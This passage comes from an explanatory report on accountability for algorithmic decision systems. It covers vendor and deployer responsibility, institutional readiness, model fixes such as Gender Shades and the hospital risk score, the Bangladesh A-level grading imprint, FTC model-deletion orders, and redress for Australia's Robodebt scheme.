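|---|---|---|
| It filters out some candidates, and the municipality discards its scores | Video interviews, as before | Mostly the recruiters, though they might not look again at people the tool had rejected |
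| It scores candidates alongside the recruiters | Two assessments, with no rule for combining them | Unclear, so a candidate would find the decision hard to contest |
| It replaces the video interviews and produces the shortlist | A ranked list | Formally the recruiters, but they would have little basis for disagreeing with the tool |

In all three cases the vendor would remain the provider and the municipality the deployer, as long as nobody modified the tool. But far more of the decision would depend on the vendor's work in the third case than in the first. The vendor described its tool as support for recruiters, who would make the decisions. Brännström and colleagues observe that this description promotes human oversight but also shifts responsibility onto the customer. They suggest that a vendor instead accept responsibility for specified parts of the decision, which would give an auditor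 something definite to check.

When the researchers returned three months later, the municipality had added formal checkpoints and new documentation routines to its hiring. That is encouraging, but the three arrangements existed only on paper, so the study does not show who would have been hired under each. One of the researchers also co-owns the auditing firm.

### Whether the institution is ready

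A deployer may have a clear duty to oversee a system but have nobody who can do it. In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) propose assessing both the model and the institution that will receive the system, and they identify five dimensions of readiness.

| Dimension | What to find out before wider use |
|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | Who can approve or stop the system, and does it fit the way staff work? |
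| Data ecosystem maturity | Can the institution obtain enough data about the people it serves? |
| Human oversight capacity | Are qualified people available to check the results and act on them? |
| Fiscal sustainability | Who will pay for maintenance and retraining after the pilot? |
| Regulatory alignment readiness | Has the institution settled consent, data sharing and how people can challenge a result? |

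The framework comes from two projects in a large public school system. One estimates young children's body measurements from photographs to identify those who may need help. Its developers collected data and built an early model within two months, but extending data collection to more schools took over six more months because each school had to approve it. The other project analyses children's speech for signs of learning difficulties. Before wider use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, precautions against stigma, and a formal process for referring children to specialists.

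A test of the model would miss problems with referral. Suppose a tool screens 50,000 children and flags 6 per cent, or 3,000. If the only nurse can examine ten children a day for 200 school days, 1,000 of the flagged children will go a year without an examination. A more accurate model might reduce false alarms, but the school system might instead need another nurse.

Legara and colleagues use the answers to decide whether a system should stay in internal testing, go into a limited pilot or spread further. They do not turn the answers into a score. Some gaps, such as an unresolved legal question about sharing data, may stop the project, while a shortage of trained operators might only limit it to a pilot.

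Two projects from one school system cannot show that the five dimensions work elsewhere, and Legara and colleagues ask independent teams to test them. They are more confident that each dimension is necessary, but the two cases do not really establish that either. Their assessment would also stay internal unless a law required the institution to share it. It could still make the European Act's impact assessment more useful, because an authority could ask for the nurse's name and timetable when a deployer promised human oversight.

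### Shared, strict and single-point responsibility

These duties fall on many people, which brings back the objection that responsibility disappears when enough people share it. The aftermath of the Ariane failure partly supports this objection, because the inquiry spread responsibility across programmers, designers, testers and managers, and no individual or team had to answer directly. Yet Kroll notes that the European Space Agency was plainly responsible as an organisation, and that it changed its engineering practices considerably. Outsiders therefore still knew whom to hold to account.

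Sharing the cost of harm among companies can weaken each one's incentive to prevent it. Suppose a fault will cause €90,000 of harm, and any one of three companies could prevent it for €40,000. If they will split the cost of the harm equally, each expects to lose €30,000, so none has a financial reason to spend €40,000 on prevention. If one company must bear the full €90,000, it will pay for prevention. The three could agree to split the €40,000, but companies that cannot see one another's work will find it hard to reach such an agreement.

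Another advantage of single-point responsibility is that it gives an injured person one place to complain. But the law may hold the wrong party responsible. Local Law 144 makes only the employer answer, although the vendor usually controls the model and the training data. If only the vendor could have prevented the fault in the example, charging the employer €90,000 would change nothing unless the employer could pass the cost on to the vendor. Within an organisation, the wrong person may be a recruiter who formally chose from a ranked list but had little control over the ranking.

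Under strict liability, which Cooper and colleagues favour for many such harms, a victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. But the law must still specify who pays, so strict liability cannot replace a clear division of roles.

The best arrangement is probably for the organisation that uses a system on people to answer to them for the whole decision, because it is the only one they deal with. That organisation should be able to demand records from its suppliers, and the forum should be able to pursue a supplier directly for the parts that only the supplier controls. The European Act comes closer to this than New York's law, partly because the European Union can impose duties on any company that sells its software there, while a city has authority over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere.

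## Repairing harm and retiring a system

Even a forum with the power to order a remedy has to work out what would repair the harm. Companies usually start by changing the model, since they can do that without anyone else's agreement. This sometimes works very well.

### Changing the model

In February 2018, the *Gender Shades* audit named three companies whose software guessed people's gender from photos of their faces: Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm behind Face++. All three products made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. The auditors had sent the companies the results two months earlier so they could respond.

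Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and added two companies the original audit had not covered (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Named in the original audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
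| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months. Their error rates fell both for women with darker skin and overall, so the improvement for those women did not come from making more errors on other people. Publicity probably helped, since Kairos and Amazon, which had not been named, did worse. But nobody had tested those two companies in 2017, so they may also have been improving.

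When IBM repeated the test itself, it found an error rate of 3.46 per cent for women with darker skin, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. An outside check is therefore worthwhile even when a company has improved its model.

The new versions corrected errors in only one task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms. Among those that check whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Better accuracy also did not settle whether the police should use such software. In June 2020, during protests over racial equality, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused sales to the police for a year, and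 Microsoft said it would not sell to them until a federal law governed the technology.

IBM's attempt to improve its data also created a new problem. The company collected a more varied set of faces from Flickr photographs whose owners had shared them under open licences but had never agreed to their use in face recognition.

#### A different target for the hospital model

A change to the model can do more when the fault lies in what the model predicts, as with the American hospital model that used past costs to represent illness. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. Patients in the top 3 per cent automatically qualified for a programme of extra care. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.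 Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, using the same method for each and changing only the target.

| What the model predicted | Share of the highest-risk 3% who were Black | Share of all costs that this 3% accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
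| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group that would get extra care, but the model was somewhat worse at finding the most expensive patients. That matters if the programme is also meant to save money.

The model's manufacturer checked the finding on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers switched to a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

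Human oversight had done much less. Doctors could consider a patient's records as well as the score, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who joined the programme were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3 per cent. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent. Here, changing the model was a better remedy than relying on doctors to correct it.

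The new target did not fix the source of the problem, which was Black patients' unequal access to care. It may also miss some of their illnesses, because a condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it. When the paper appeared in 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues and the manufacturer were still planning to add the improvement to a future version. A better score also does not help patients who have already missed extra care.

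### The A-level grading algorithm in Bangladesh

An algorithm's effects can also persist after it is withdrawn. The fullest study of this is by Ehsan and colleagues, who coined the term "algorithmic imprint" while investigating what happened to A-level students in Bangladesh in 2020.

A-levels are British school-leaving exams that students take in more than 160 countries. In Bangladesh, entering one subject cost about $574, and the results largely determined where a student could go to university. When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the exam boards cancelled the exams. Around the start of April, teachers learned that grades would depend on three things instead:

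- a grade that the teacher estimated for each student from earlier work and practice exams
- a ranking of the students in each subject, with no ties
- a statistical adjustment, called standardisation, that used the grades, the ranking and the school's past results.

The adjustment could not run without the ranking, though most people would call only the adjustment an algorithm. The adjustment needed students in strict order, so the boards told teachers to choose even between students they thought equally good. Teachers did not know this was the reason.

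The method was a poor fit for Bangladesh. Many students there do little during the year and study intensely for the last 30 to 60 days, so their earlier work did not reliably show how they would have done in the final exam. Few of the schools in the study had kept careful records, because marks before the final exam had never mattered. To fill the gap, some schools set students five to ten years of past papers in each subject, and many students copied from the published answers. Teachers also customarily marked practice exams harshly to make students work harder, and many wrongly assumed that the algorithm would allow for this.

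The boards published the algorithmic grades on 11 August, and students protested in many countries. On 17 August Cambridge International, the board whose timeline the study follows, withdrew the grades worldwide and promised that no student would receive a grade lower than their teacher's estimate.

#### Why the ranking survived

Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers, most of them twice. All 33 students' revised grades were the same as before or higher, and most students were happy with them. But the boards had gone back to the estimates that teachers submitted in June, which teachers had made while also ranking their students, and nobody asked the teachers to grade again.

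Suppose a teacher thinks five students all deserve an A. After having to rank them, the teacher may feel that the fifth cannot be as good as the first, and give that student a B. The B remains even after the board removes the standardisation. Several teachers in the study described the ranking as the algorithm's ghost, and every teacher said they would have graded differently without it.

The study does not show how much difference this made. A teacher can rank five students and still give all of them an A, so the rule against ties did not force anyone to lower a grade. Measuring the effect would require comparing the June grades with new ones given without a ranking, and no such grades exist. The interviews also began almost a year after the events, and interviewers introduced the idea of an imprint through prompts in the second round, which may have encouraged people to find one. It is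 well established that the boards kept grades made under the algorithm's rules, but not that this disadvantaged many students.

Some other effects did not depend on grades. Teachers had done weeks of extra work, much of it only to provide the algorithm's inputs, and the boards paid them nothing for it. Because students could not reach the boards, they blamed their teachers. One teacher with more than twenty years' experience had 83 missed calls within two hours on results day. Students later brought flowers and apologised, but changing the grades could not have repaired their relationship with the teachers for them.

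The boards could have asked for new grades without rankings. That would have delayed results while universities were allocating places, so a quick rule that lowered nobody's grade was a reasonable first step. The boards could then have offered a new assessment to any student who wanted one.

### What happens after organisations abandon an algorithm

The exam boards did more than most organisations. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, including chatbots, police software and tools for allocating benefits. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms and were still using the other 16. The researchers divided the process into six phases, which can repeat or occur out of order.

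| Phase | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The public learns that an algorithm exists or does harm | Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for over a year before the public knew |
| Diagnosis | Critics collect evidence | In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and nurses estimated how a planned algorithm would affect 1,200 home-care patients |
| Dissemination | Critics reach a wider audience | Oregon stopped using a child-welfare tool two weeks after an Associated Press story |
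| Dialogue | The owner answers critics, or denies the problem | A manager at an eating disorder charity accused a critic of its chatbot of lying, then retracted this |
| Decision | The owner or a public authority keeps, changes or ends the algorithm | A Dutch court stopped a system for predicting benefit fraud because it violated privacy rights |
| Death | The organisation moves on, and people seek redress | Exam boards replaced the algorithmic A-level grades |

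Most of the abandoned algorithms ended because an organisation chose to stop using them. Going to court took much longer. Lawyers for people on Medicaid in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement.

In most cases, organisations that had already used the algorithm on people did not reconsider the resulting decisions. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, employers did not look again at rejected CVs, and child-welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations. Two exceptions were the A-level grades and Idaho, where the settlement restored home-care budgets that an algorithm had cut.

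Payments were also rare. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to families it had falsely accused of benefit fraud. In Arkansas, three people whose home care an algorithm had severely reduced won $460,000 between them, while hundreds of others in a similar position got nothing. The state had to pay the whole amount, with no contribution from the organisation that had developed the algorithm. Johnson and colleagues found no payments for non-financial harm, such as humiliation or distress.

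An algorithm that one city retires can still be used elsewhere. After Los Angeles stopped using PredPol's policing software, the company renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other cities. Another police technology company bought Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and still maintains versions of the software.

These findings come from public documents, so they would miss an employer that quietly reread old applications. Johnson and colleagues also give no exact count of the cases in which past decisions stood. They chose cases with plenty of public information, which are likely to be ones with unusually strong public pressure. If so, organisations that withdraw an algorithm without publicity probably reopen even fewer decisions.

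### Four responses to harm

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* defines four terms that help describe what these organisations did and did not do. *Recourse* stops the harm. *Repair* corrects it, aiming to return the injured person to their earlier position. *Reparation* compensates them, and *prevention* keeps the harm from happening. Johnson and colleagues use "repair" differently, to mean fixing the algorithm. Under these four definitions, a new version of the hospital model would be recourse and prevention, but a patient who had missed extra care would still need repair.

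A response has to be achievable, and the parties have to agree to it or be made to accept it. Both depend on how the market is organised. For example, in a hypothetical hospital, doctors dictate notes to a transcription model, which adds them to patients' electronic records. A sepsis model reads the records and estimates each patient's risk. The transcription company then releases an update that is better overall but mistranscribes a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. As a result, the sepsis model underestimates some patients' risk, and doctors respond too late.

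The table shows how the hospital's options would differ in three kinds of market.

| Market | Recourse | Repair | Reparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical integration: each of a few competing firms supplies the records, the transcription and the sepsis model | The hospital may be unable to drop one part, and moving to a rival means replacing everything | The firm can test every part, but will follow its own priorities | The hospital cannot see much inside the firm, but can compare it with rivals |
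| Horizontal integration: one firm controls the models, and another company runs the records | The hospital may have to give up both models together | The records company can help find the fault, but the models' owner has little competition | The hospital is one of many customers and has little bargaining power |
| Free market: many independent firms supply each part | The hospital can easily change sepsis models, but a new one may rely on the same faulty notes | The firms may not know of one another, so the cause is hard to find | Discounts are easy to get, but a lawsuit requires knowing who caused the error |

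The hospital can help prevent harm in any of these markets by relying less on the sepsis model. What suppliers can do depends more on the market. A vertically integrated firm can test a transcription update with its own sepsis model before releasing it, while independent firms would need common standards and a way to warn one another.

Competition therefore makes it easier to leave a bad supplier, but it also makes bad suppliers harder to identify. The argument is plausible, but it comes from economic theory and existing research rather than interviews or real disputes. The example also leaves patients with few options of their own. A hospital can negotiate a discount on its licence, but the discount does not help a patient whose sepsis the hospital treated late.

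### Orders to delete a model

When a company has built a model from data it had no right to use, deleting only the data leaves it with most of what it gained, because it can go on selling the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has therefore ordered several companies to delete the models as well.

Everalbum, a photo storage company, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it to delete the pictures of people who had closed their accounts, face data from people who had not agreed to its use, and the models and algorithms it had developed with customers' photos. In 2022 the FTC required the owners of Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent, to destroy algorithms derived from those data and pay $1.5 million. In 2023 it banned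 Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, from using face recognition for five years and ordered the chain to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them.

Deletion takes away a company's reward for breaking the law, which a small fine might not do. But the people in Everalbum's photographs got no money from it, and shoppers whom Rite Aid's staff had wrongly followed or searched were no better off.

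An order can also miss some models derived from the original model or its data. Ehsan and colleagues point out that after Facebook stopped using its face recognition system, models trained with the same data remained elsewhere in the company. If a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Even inside one company, a regulator can identify the affected models only if staff recorded which data went into each.

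Deletion is harder to justify for a large general-purpose model. If a tiny fraction of its training data was unlawful, the loss from destroying the whole model might far exceed the harm the company had done. A regulator might settle for retraining or a fine, and the fine would have to be larger than the company's gain to have the same effect as deletion.

Deleting a model can also hinder an investigation, because an investigator may need to run it to find out whom it harmed. A court or regulator could avoid this by keeping a sealed copy until the investigation is over.

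### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long it can take to repair harm and retire a system. It used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, so there was no model to retrain. From 2015 to 2019, the government divided people's annual earnings from tax records evenly across the year and compared the result with the earnings they had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits.

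The fault is clear in the case of someone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She had truthfully reported no earnings while unemployed, but by this calculation she would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight, and the government could demand money back. People then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were several years old.

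In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. The following week it accepted in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It later refunded or cancelled debts. In 2021 a court approved a class action settlement that added A$112 million in compensation. After a royal commission investigated the scheme, lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

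A court approved the new settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of that is refunds and cancelled debts, which only put people back where they should have been. About 125,000 people are to receive compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. If they shared the A$475 million equally, each would get A$3,800 before any deductions.

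Recourse came in 2019, but a court did not approve much of the reparation until more than six years later. Litigation continued in August 2026, when the company that had financed the class action went to an appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

The government also had to make sure that compensation for the welfare system's earlier mistake didn't reduce recipients' benefits. Many recipients still claim benefits, and a payment that counted as income could have reduced them. In September 2026, Parliament passed a law to exempt the payments, a week after it was introduced, according to OPAX's bill tracker, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

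### A sequence for withdrawing a system

These cases suggest a sequence of steps for an organisation that has decided to withdraw a system. Suppose a welfare agency is about to stop using software that scores people for fraud risk.

1. The agency should first list the past decisions that the scores influenced, including stopped payments, investigations and demands for money. It then has to choose between reversing them all and reviewing them one by one. If there are 12,000 stopped payments and each review takes half an hour, the work would take 6,000 hours, or about four people a year. Restoring the payments first and reviewing them later would give some money to people who had cheated, but innocent people would not have to wait. A blanket reversal is harder for an employer, because other people now have the jobs.

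2. Before switching the software off, the agency should save its records: the scores, the data behind them, the version of the model that produced each one, and what staff did next. Otherwise nobody will be able to check the list of decisions. Once it has a secure copy, it should remove the fraud flags from people's working files and ask any other agency that received them to do the same.

3. The agency then needs to find the systems that depend on the scores. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms built into public services. When courts struck down tools for assessing people's care, officials had to rush to arrange a replacement, for example by training human assessors. The agency should prepare its replacement before the software goes, and check whether anyone has used the scores to train another model.

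4. Work practices need separate attention, because staff may carry on with routines that existed only for the software. A manager can go through each form, target and deadline and ask whether the agency would still want it. In Bangladesh, this question would have led the exam boards to the ranking. Caseworkers may also have lost the habit of judging cases themselves, or the agency may have cut the staff who used to do it.

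5. The people affected should hear from the agency as soon as it has the list, even if the other work is unfinished. The letter should say what happened, what the agency has already corrected, how to claim for other losses, and who outside the agency can hear an appeal. Some losses will not be in the records, such as a loan someone took out to repay a false debt. Where the agency already knows what it owes, it should pay without waiting for a claim, since in Arkansas the money went only to the three people who had sued.
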